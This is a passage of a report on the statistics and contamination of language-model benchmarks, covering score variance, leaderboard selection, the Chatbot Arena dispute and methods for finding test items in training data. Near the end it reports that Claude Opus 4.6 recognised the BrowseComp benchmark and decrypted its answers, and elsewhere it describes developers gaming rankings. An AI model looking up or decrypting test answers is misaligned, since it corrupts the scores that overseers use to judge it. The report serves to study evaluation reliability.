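In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models 20 times each. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between runs of the same model, and moving one model between computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. They then retested several small models that other teams had trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning. The improvements all fell within the range of the starting model's own scores. Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME 2024.

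The teams that announced the gains hadn't shown that they were real, but this result doesn't prove that the reinforcement learning achieved nothing. A real gain of two points would be lost in a range of 15, and detecting it would take many runs and more questions.

Prompts and grader settings cause a different problem, because adding questions may not average out their effect. If a prompt format lowers a model's score by three points on average, it will do so on 500 questions or on 50,000. In simulations reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), ordinary confidence intervals became less trustworthy as the number of questions grew, because the intervals shrank while the error from the choice of prompt and judge stayed the same. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests language models as graders. Rewording a grader's prompt moved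 the results by more than 5 points in one pairing of grader and model, while changing the grader's temperature moved them by at most 0.6. The prompt's effect was different in another pairing, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the bank's standard error of 2.0 points, the correct figure would be between 3.3 and 5.0 points. The bank's figure is probably less of an underestimate, since both versions get the same prompt and grader. The bank can check by repeating the comparison with a few other sensible prompts and seeing whether the gain remains.

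### When a safety test finds no failures

Suppose the bank sends its model 500 requests for help with hiding income from the tax office, and the model refuses every one. The formula for the standard error then gives zero, as though the bank knew for certain that the model never fails. A better approach is to work out how high the failure rate *q* could be without making such a clean result surprising. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

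n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *q*, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time.

For the bank, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. If customers make 100,000 such requests a year, the result is compatible with up to 600 failures. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the bank would need 30,000 trials without a failure. The rule also applies to ordinary benchmarks, so a perfect score on 30 AIME questions is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

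The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, but safety testers often write ten paraphrases of each request. If the model responds the same way to all ten, 500 prompts amount to 50 trials and the bound is 6%. A grader that misses half the failures also doubles the bound, to 6/n. And the bound holds only for requests like those in the test, which may be much milder than what a determined fraudster would try.

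### Picking the winner

So far the bank has had one tuned model. In practice, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, test them all and keep the best. The best checkpoint's score is then too high on average, because a checkpoint with a lucky score is more likely to come first.

If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.54 standard errors on average. With two checkpoints the excess is 0.56 standard errors, and with 50 it is 2.25. For the bank, 1.54 standard errors is 3.1 points, which is most of its gain. However, the checkpoints answered the same questions, so their errors are not independent. A paired standard error of 2.0 points implies a correlation of about 0.5, which reduces the excess to 1.54 × √(1 − 0.5) × 2.0, or about 2.2 points, still more than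 half of the gain.

Checkpoints may also really differ in quality, and then choosing the top scorer is sensible. But it is a mistake to report the same score that was used to choose it. The bank could choose the checkpoint on 250 of its questions and score it on the other 250, though the standard error would be larger. Alternatively, it could write new questions for the final test.

Public leaderboards select winners in the same way. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this selection inflates the top score among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from the 500, ranked the entries again, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller sets, they concluded that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.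 The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were in a leading group that the benchmark could not reliably rank.

Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

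### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use.

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased models on the site under false names and published only the best result. They counted 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The abstract of the conference version adds, without naming Meta, that the one model the company made public took second place.

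Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. They also simulated the benefit of private testing, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent: about 100 points from ten variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

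LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. The response also points out that the error bars of the identical copies overlapped, and that any developer may test several variants. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants, and that benchmarks are partly meant to identify the best variant.

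LMArena is right about the simulation and the overlap, but even by its own figure the problem isn't negligible. Hays, Li and colleagues mention in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that the top model was beating the 20th-ranked one only 58% of the time. On the usual scale for such scores, that gap is 56 points, or about three points per place, so 11 points of luck could move a model up four places. With error bars as wide as those of the identical copies, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points by chance.

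Both sides have a stake in the matter. Several of the people who wrote the study worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena's paid evaluation service had $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

Arena has since changed some of its practices. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new weighting of votes in July 2025 widened the error bars. Since September 2025, models that their developers tested anonymously before release have been tagged "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes. This should help, since the luck that got a model chosen doesn't affect the new votes. But Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, has no rule for discarding the earlier votes. If half of a model's votes date from before its selection, about half of the luck remains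 in its score.

The policy still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time, but the policy does neither.

Publishing everything wouldn't fully solve the problem. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can improve its chance of first place by openly submitting copies of a competitive model, because each copy is scored on a different sample of votes. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved would receive the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scored well by chance would gain its developer almost nothing.

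## What counts as contamination

The bank also assumed that the benchmark's questions were new to its model. Researchers call it contamination when they aren't, but they use the word in different ways. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any leakage of evaluation data into training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) reports that the field has no unified definition, and that some researchers say "non-contamination" when an overlap doesn't raise the score. A benchmark question found in a training file is therefore contamination under the first usage, but may not be under the second if it didn't raise the score.

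This report distinguishes four terms. Exposure, as before, means that an item or a close variant is in the training data. Memorization means that the model can reproduce the item or its answer. Contamination is exposure, or a leak during the test itself, that breaks the assumption that the items are new. Inflation is the number of points that contamination adds to the score.

Exposure can occur without memorization, memorization without contamination, and contamination without a higher score. A model may meet a benchmark question once among trillions of words and retain nothing it could repeat. Suppose the law requires a bank to state its overdraft notice word for word, so the bank trains the model on the notice and tests whether it can recite it. The model has memorized the notice, but the test is not contaminated, because nobody assumed that the notice was new to the model. A contaminated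 item does not raise the score if the model would have answered it correctly anyway. A model may also fail to use what it has memorized, as Magar and Schwartz found in a 2022 study that Cheng and colleagues discuss.

### Inflation as a comparison between two models

Inflation is a counterfactual quantity:

inflation = the model's score − the score of the same model trained without the exposed items.

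Suppose 20 of the bank's 500 questions were in its tuning data, and the tuned model answers all 20 correctly. A copy tuned without them might still have answered 14 of the 20. The inflation is then six questions, or 1.2 points, although the exposed items contribute four points to the score. If exposure affects only the exposed items,

inflation = share of items exposed × (accuracy on them − accuracy a clean model would have had on them).

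The clean model rarely exists, because training it would cost as much as training the original. Researchers often compare exposed items with unexposed ones instead, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. Comparing an old benchmark with a new one has the same weakness. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers to a prompt above the worse one. Models score about 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2*, which uses new prompts written by people. The new test was also designed to be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much contamination inflated the old scores.

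### What can leak

Take a benchmark question that asks what $1,000 is worth after two years at 4% interest, compounded annually. The answer is $1,081.60. The training data could give it away in several forms:

| Form of leak | What the training data might contain |
|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The question and its answer, word for word |
| Paraphrase | The same sum, retold as a story about Ana's savings account |
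| Translation | The question and its answer in Spanish |
| Question without answer | A forum post that asks the question and gets no reply |
| Answer leakage | A page that lists the benchmark's answers by question number |
| Method leakage | A worked solution for $2,500 at 3% over five years |

A test question without its answer is often harmless in pre-training data, but it can cause contamination in post-training. A stronger model may write an answer for the model being trained to imitate, or a reward may reinforce correct answers that the trained model finds itself.

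Method leakage is the hardest form of contamination to separate from ordinary teaching, since people also learn methods such as compound interest from worked examples. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item, even when the wording or setting is different. They also count examples that pose a more general task or supply the key insight. By this standard, they found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. One of these problems is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a stock exercise that any large collection of code would probably contain. The result may reflect the choice of problems in MBPP as much as Olmo's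 data, because test designers can never safely assume that stock exercises are new to a model.

### How test items get into training

Pre-training data may include test items among a large amount of other text. SFT uses far fewer examples, often in the same question-and-answer format as the test. Preference pairs can also contain test items. If those pairs train only the reward model, the language model may never be trained on the items, but it will still get higher rewards for answers that the reward model has learned to score highly.

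Reinforcement learning prompts can also contain test items. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team, which reports ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error.

**TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback.** Some overlaps in preference data are deliberate. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* by having four language models answer each of 63,967 prompts and having GPT-4 score the answers. To cover truthfulness, they included all the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and they name it as a source. According to *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024), this part of the collection has 817 questions and 3,268 answers. This overlap becomes a problem when someone trains a model on UltraFeedback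 and then reports its TruthfulQA score.

Lambert, posting as natolambert in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, warned the maintainers of a public leaderboard that Zephyr-7b-beta and a model from Lambert's institute had been trained on UltraFeedback. Lambert said this had likely given them an unrealistic boost. A maintainer asked for a list of models to flag, and the discussion then stopped.

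Later experiments do not show such a boost. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model on a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, and its TruthfulQA score still rose from 56.6% to 69.3%. When they trained the same starting model only on 811 pairs with TruthfulQA prompts, it scored 55.7%, slightly below where it began. But 811 pairs is a small set, and measuring inflation would require a run on the whole collection with the TruthfulQA prompts left in, which Ivison and colleagues don't report. A small effect is plausible, though, because the pairs contain other models' answers, ranked by GPT-4, and don't reveal the benchmark's own answer key.

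**RewardBench in Skywork's data.** Test prompts can also enter training data through a teacher model, without anyone copying a benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of about 80,000 preference pairs assembled from public sources. A reward model trained on them took first place on RewardBench. Lambert then reported, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, that the pairs overlapped with the test. A search for shared runs of at least seven words matched 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them in mathematics and programming.

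Lambert traced the problem to Magpie Ultra, one of the public sources. Its makers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and had it invent users' requests. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained the model on some of the test prompts, which it then reproduced. A developer who checked only where the data came from would have seen newly generated requests and missed the overlap. Other matches may exist because the test borrowed from training data. RewardBench took part of its material from an older benchmark, which had drawn on popular training sets such as Alpaca.

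Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained their two reward models, which is close to the counterfactual comparison. The smaller model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Differences of half a point could be noise between training runs, but the result gives no sign that the overlap had inflated the scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preferences in the removed pairs differed from RewardBench's. Llama wrote the answers in Magpie Ultra and another reward model labelled them, so the two datasets could share a prompt without agreeing on what made the better answer. They also found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in another widely used collection, Preference 700K, and for 381 in Nectar.

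Skywork's next generation of reward models raised new suspicions. The flagship is the model that agreed unusually often with wrong answer keys in Land and Bikel's audit, and the company did not release the model's training data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) tested the flagship on 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, another test of reward models. These questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which does not change the right answer. The flagship's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The flagship had probably adapted to the wording of this test. Wang regards contamination as possible but unproven, and training on similarly worded questions from elsewhere might have caused the same drop.

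### When the judge is related to the teacher

Developers often train a model on answers from a stronger one and use a language model to judge the result. If the teacher and the judge are the same model or closely related models, the student may score well because it has picked up habits that the judge scores highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

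They took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. Using SFT, they then trained three copies of a small pre-trained model, Mistral-7B, one on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. The resulting students competed in pairs on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges. For each student, let *own* be its win rate when its own teacher judges and *other* its win rate when its opponent's teacher judges. The formula of Li and colleagues simplifies to

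leakage score = average over the two students of (own − other) / (own + other).

If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 23.6% means that each judge prefers its own student about 62% of the time. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
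| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but both pairs with a large score include Gemini. The table would look much the same if Gemini favoured its own students and the other two judges were neutral. The score also compares judges only with each other, so it can't show which is wrong. A separate test against human verdicts provides better evidence. In that test, GPT-4 judged answers from models trained on its output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. It wrongly preferred their answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

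Li and colleagues ran further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The leakage score was still 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts, when the training answers came from a model that had itself learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% with different judges from the same series as the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% with judges from older series. When the teachers only chose between two answers and the students learned from those choices by DPO, the score was 5.2%. This suggests that most of the effect comes from imitating the teacher's text.

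The judges don't seem to recognize their students, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained for the purpose, however, could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Style appears to explain part of the leakage. When a language model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic habits while keeping the content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions, where style matters less, showed the least leakage.

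Preference leakage is a fault in the grader and can occur even when every test question is new, though Li and colleagues call it a contamination problem. If the bank had trained its model on GPT-4o's answers and used GPT-4o as the judge, writing fresh questions would not help. The bank would need an unrelated judge, and preferably some human verdicts to check that judge against.

### Looking up the answer during the test

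A model that can search the web may find the test there, even if its training data were clean. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of leak. At the mildest level, the search results include links to a benchmark or to a site that commonly hosts benchmark data. At the next, the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question or the passage behind it. At the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer.

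Wang and colleagues tested agents on six medical benchmarks, whose questions often circulate on exam-preparation sites. Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, one of the older tests. It answered 97.5% of questions correctly when it found a page with the answer and no page with only the question, compared with 84.4% when it found only suspicious web addresses. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA.

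It is much less clear how far this raised the scores. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, on 149 questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious address turned up. With so few questions, the standard error of the overall score alone is about 3.5 points. The comparison is also valid only if the groups of questions are equally hard, which looks doubtful. On MedQA, the agent scored lower where such an address turned up (88.0%) than where none did (92.8%). A likely explanation is that it searched more on hard questions and so came across more of these sites. Rerunning the same questions with the leaking pages blocked would be a fairer comparison.

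### Hard cases

A test question isn't contaminated just because it depends on a theorem that the model learned in pre-training. The test is meant to measure that knowledge, and the theorem will help with many other questions. But if the training text also applied the theorem to this very problem, the model would have learned the solution too, and the question would no longer be new.

Whether release notes count as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to show. Software projects publish these notes to explain what each version fixed, so a model trained on them may be able to repair a bug in SWE-bench without diagnosing it, even if the benchmark itself was not copied into the training data. If the score is supposed to show that a model can repair bugs nobody has solved, the notes are contamination, because the programmer who first repaired the bug didn't have them. They are not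 contamination for a model meant to help people upgrade old software, since that work requires knowing the published fixes and programmers routinely read release notes themselves.

Many benchmarks come with an official training split, a set of questions similar to the test questions that developers may train on. Training on it leaves the test questions new to the model as long as the split contains none of them, which Ravaut and colleagues warn is not guaranteed in very large datasets. But a model trained on thousands of questions from the same source has an advantage over one that wasn't, so comparing their scores partly measures how much each was trained on such questions.

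A developer can get the same advantage without an official split, by writing or generating many questions of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues tested how far the gains from such training generalize. They trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, using worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half used for training and the half the model had not seen, but it did not rise on TrueDetective, a related set of mysteries. They call this pattern shallow generalization. The comparison is weak, since Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective when guessing would give about 24%, and a test that hard might not show a real improvement.

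One argument for calling this contamination is that people read a MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning. If practice raises the score by 20 points but leaves reasoning elsewhere unchanged, the score misleads them in the same way as one raised by a leaked answer key. The practice may also be unintentional, because a large training collection can contain many near-copies of a benchmark's questions.

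The case for calling it learning is that the model solved problems it had never seen. Researchers have traditionally tested machine learning models this way, on new questions from the same source as the training questions. If the bank's customers ask questions like those in the benchmark, training on such questions makes the model more useful to them. A definition of contamination that included similar questions would also be hard to limit, since all relevant training data resembles the test to some degree. Cheng and colleagues cite work that explicitly excludes prior understanding of a task from contamination.

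Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a model's score with. Practice on similar questions causes no inflation if the baseline is the score the model would have had without seeing the test items, but the whole gain is inflation if the baseline model never saw anything like the benchmark. The narrower comparison fits the bank's premise that the items were new. Gains that don't extend beyond the benchmark are then evidence against a different premise, that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

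A benchmark's designers can make the two kinds of gain easier to tell apart. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether agents improve with experience at business tasks, puts five training tasks and five test tasks in each group. Each training task demonstrates some of the rules of a simulated business, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways, so an agent that only reuses a template from training should fail. *GDPevo* also specifies in advance which parts of each test task the training covers, what knowledge should carry over and what will change. The bank could similarly train on questions about overdrafts and questions about foreign currency, then test on questions from customers who have overdrawn their accounts abroad.

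## Searching the training data for benchmark questions

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for benchmark questions. Developers usually do this before training and delete whatever they find, which is called decontamination. Exact copies are easy to find, but reworded or translated questions are harder, and it is harder still to remove them without also deleting ordinary teaching material on the same subject.

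### Matching runs of words

Suppose the earlier question about compound interest is one of the bank's 500 and reads: "A customer deposits $1,000 in a savings account that pays 4% interest per year, compounded annually. How much is in the account after two years?" The oldest method checks whether a training text contains the same runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, as the question.

A program first normalises both texts by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation, which leaves 25 words in the question. It then splits the question into overlapping runs, here of eight words each: words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9 and so on, for 18 runs in all. Next it looks for these runs in the training text and calculates

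overlap = runs found in the training text ÷ runs in the benchmark question.

If the overlap reaches a threshold, such as 50%, the program flags the text.

A word-for-word copy scores 100% even in the middle of a long web page, because the formula divides by the length of the question, not the page. But changing "savings account" to "savings plan", "annually" to "yearly" and "two" to "2" reduces the overlap to zero, because no eight consecutive words stay the same. Text that reveals nothing about the answer can also score highly. A training example might repeat the question's first sentence and then ask, "Must the bank report the interest to the tax office?" It shares nine of the 18 runs, so the program flags it.

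Longer runs produce fewer such false alarms but miss more edited copies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports using runs of eight tokens for questions instead of the default five. Other developers add a second check. *MeditronFO* (2026), on medical models, describes flagging any text that shares a run of eight tokens with a benchmark prompt, then aligning the two texts to discard coincidental matches. *IronLLM* (2026) reports giving rare runs more weight than common ones and also checking whether the answers overlapped.

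The thresholds have also varied. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words, but a bug left some overlaps in the data and retraining was too expensive. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta measured the share of a test question's tokens in eight-token runs that also appeared in the pre-training data, and chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark. The Tülu 3 team also used eight-token runs. It counted a test question as matched if more than half of its tokens lay in runs shared with a single training example, and a dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of any benchmark's questions. If words are counted instead of tokens, the tax question covers 16 of the savings question's 25 words, or 64%, so the score depends on the formula as well as the threshold.

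These searches usually find very few matching documents. *K2-Horizon* reports a search for questions from 208 benchmarks, in which the highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in the SFT data for reasoning. *FLUX* (2026) reports only 243 matching documents among about 62 million, but they overlapped with 517 benchmark items, 322 of them from MMLU. The possible effect on a score depends on the share of benchmark items exposed, so the share of matching documents is a poor guide to it.

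*FLUX* describes the remaining data as free of contamination, but a search for matching words cannot establish that. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

### Embeddings and model judges

To find reworded questions, developers compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *u* and *v* are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

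cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of *u* as a vector. Identical texts score 1, and the score falls as the texts become less alike. Developers often cut long documents into chunks first, because a single question barely changes the embedding of a whole page.

A language model can also read a tuning example and a benchmark question and judge whether the example gives away the question. Checking every pair this way is rarely practical. If the bank has 20,000 tuning examples and the benchmark has 500 questions, there are 10 million pairs. Developers therefore use n-grams or embeddings to make a shortlist, and the model reads only the pairs on it.

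The table applies all three methods to the savings question. The cosine values are invented for illustration.

| Training text | Shared eight-word runs | Cosine | What a judge should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word-for-word copy | 18 of 18 | 1.00 | Same question |
| "Ana puts $1,000 into savings at 4%, with interest added once a year. What will she have two years later?" | 0 of 18 | 0.88 | Same question |
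| The first sentence, then the question about the tax office | 9 of 18 | 0.90 | Different question |
| The same wording with $2,500, 3% and five years | 5 of 18 | 0.96 | Depends on the definition |

An overlap threshold of 50% catches the copy but misses the paraphrase and wrongly flags the tax question. No cosine threshold does much better. At 0.85 it flags all four texts, and at 0.95 it misses the paraphrase but flags the version with new numbers. Only the judge can separate Ana's question from the tax question. Its decision on the version with new numbers will depend on whether its instructions define a worked method as a leak.

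### How often each method is right

In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured how reliable such rules are on 16 open collections of mathematics problems for RLVR, about 1.67 million items in total. An existing search had compared these items with 1,949 questions from six benchmarks and produced 21,796 candidate pairs. Two reviewers labelled 594 of these pairs without seeing the similarity scores, and agreed on 89.4% of them before a third pass settled the rest. Xin set aside three collections and some benchmark questions as a second sample to test whether a rule that worked on one set of data would work on another.

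In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real leaks, and recall is the share of real leaks that the rule flagged. Each cell gives the main sample's figure first, then the second sample's.

| Rule | Items removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82 | 100% / 100% | 9% / 7% |
| Exact match or word overlap | 1,021 | 18% / 70% | 26% / 30% |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 2,720 | 22% / 67% | 67% / 88% |
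| The same, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 5% / 16% | 100% / 99% |
| Existing rule with a model judge | 1,314 | 95% / 98% | 99% / 98% |

The precision of word overlap differs greatly between the two samples, so a team can't safely copy a threshold from someone else's data. The rule with the judge does well on both samples. Its true recall is probably lower than reported, though, because Xin counted only leaks among pairs that word matching or embeddings had already found.

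Xin also checked every candidate match for a sample of 80 training items. The 0.80 rule would have removed 59 of them, but 52 of those were different problems. Xin counts a problem with the same template but new numbers as different, so a developer with a stricter definition might defend some of those removals.

Removing too much may do little harm, since even the 0.80 rule deleted less than 1% of the data. A developer with millions of problems could accept that loss, but the bank, with 20,000 examples, might lose much of its data on savings accounts. A rule that flags too much also makes it impossible to tell how much exposure there was, because most of its matches are false.

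A cosine threshold of 0.80 works much better for drawing up a shortlist. *IronLLM* sent pairs above that value to a model judge and then to human reviewers. The low threshold did little harm because these more accurate checks made the final decision.

### NVIDIA's search for Nemotron 3.5

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search in unusual detail. NVIDIA looked for questions from 30 benchmarks in the post-training data of two models, checking both SFT examples and reinforcement learning prompts. It points out that contamination can make the final model worse as well as inflate its scores, because developers use the same benchmarks to choose between checkpoints.

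The search had four stages:

1. Normalisation reduced each training sample to its problem statement, meaning the user's request or the reinforcement learning prompt, and stripped out text that recurred throughout a dataset.
2. Retrieval compared the sample with every benchmark question, using runs of 8 and 13 words and embeddings of 512-byte chunks. For each question, it shortlisted the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each measure. A pair went forward only if its cosine was at least 0.75 or its word overlap at least 50%.
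3. For verification, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining pair and chose one of six labels. Four counted as contamination: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage and method leakage. The others were for pairs that shared only a topic or format, and for unrelated pairs. The judge also rated from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give.
4. Removal deleted a sample if any of its pairs had a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

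NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, 14,793 from the SFT data and 5,878 from the reinforcement learning data. These were about 0.09% of the samples, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total. The share of questions with a match varied widely between benchmarks. It was a quarter in MATH-500 and about 15% in IFBench (a test of following instructions) and KernelBench (a test of writing code for graphics chips). MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had 1,254 of the matched questions. Eight benchmarks had no matches, most of them recent tests of agents or expert knowledge.

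A search for matching words would have missed many of the removed samples. Some were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese and changed to require a value derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A popular puzzle about a short journey appeared in RLHF prompts in other languages, with a distance of 50 metres instead of 500. Task descriptions from Terminal-Bench appeared almost word for word in reinforcement learning prompts for agents, but with different file paths and setup instructions added at the start. The solutions to some mathematics problems included the answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam as one step.

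Nobody knows how many leaks real training data contain, so NVIDIA tested the pipeline on leaks it had made. It altered every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond in 13 ways, most of them at four strengths, and mixed the altered versions with questions from other benchmarks in the same field. The judge flagged 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of those from GPQA, and wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. Word overlap alone found only about a quarter of the altered questions, and embeddings found about half.

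The results depended heavily on the kind of alteration. These are the shares that at least one of the three methods caught:

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (word-for-word copy) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Problem restated more generally | 73.6% | 65.0% |
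| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

If the judge missed real leaks as often as these artificial ones, about 3,000 to 5,500 contaminated samples would have stayed in the data. This estimate is rough because the mix of alterations is artificial. Some of the misses were also harmless, since NVIDIA counted every altered question as a leak, even if it had lost too many words for anyone to recognise the original.

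In other ways the test was easier than the real search. Each shortlist was drawn from at most about 20,000 samples, compared with more than 20 million in the actual data. If the training data held many copies of a benchmark question, some could fill its shortlist and leave the rest unread. Raising only one false alarm is also less impressive than it looks, because the unrelated questions came from other benchmarks and did not include problems that differ from a test question only in their numbers. Those are the problems reviewers and developers disagree about.

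The leaks that remain are probably the most heavily altered. If someone later compares a model's accuracy on exposed and unexposed questions, the "unexposed" group will include questions whose translations or generalised versions were in the training data.

NVIDIA also did not search the responses in its SFT data. If a user asked for a practice quiz and the response contained a benchmark question, the search would have missed it. NVIDIA supplements the search with CoDeC, which tests the trained model for traces of a benchmark.

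### Canary strings

Benchmark creators can make their files easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random identifier that should appear nowhere else, and asking others not to train on any document that contains it. Model developers can then filter out these documents with a simple text search, without having a copy of the benchmark. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on a document that contained it.

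This works only when a copy keeps the canary string and the developer filters for it. Someone who posts the savings question on a forum will leave the string out. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), benchmark answers reach the public web through academic papers, blog posts and reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Paraphrases and translations also lack the string, as do the original sources of a benchmark's questions, such as an exam paper that was online for years before anyone turned it into a test.

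The canary string can also appear without the questions, for instance in an article about canaries, so a model may reproduce it without having seen any test items. A model may also have seen every test item and still be unable to reproduce the string.

Some authors encrypt their questions so that web crawlers collect only unreadable text. But Anthropic found that in some runs of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

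### When the pre-training data are out of reach

The bank can search its own tuning data the way NVIDIA did. With at most 24 candidates for each of its 500 questions, a judge would read no more than 12,000 pairs. The search should cover prompts, replies, both answers in each preference pair, and anything a teacher model generated. But the bank may be unable to search the pre-training data of the open-weight model it tuned, because developers often don't release that data. A clean result for the tuning data therefore shows only that the bank introduced no detectable leaks. The base model may have memorized the questions before tuning, as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models probably did with MATH-500.

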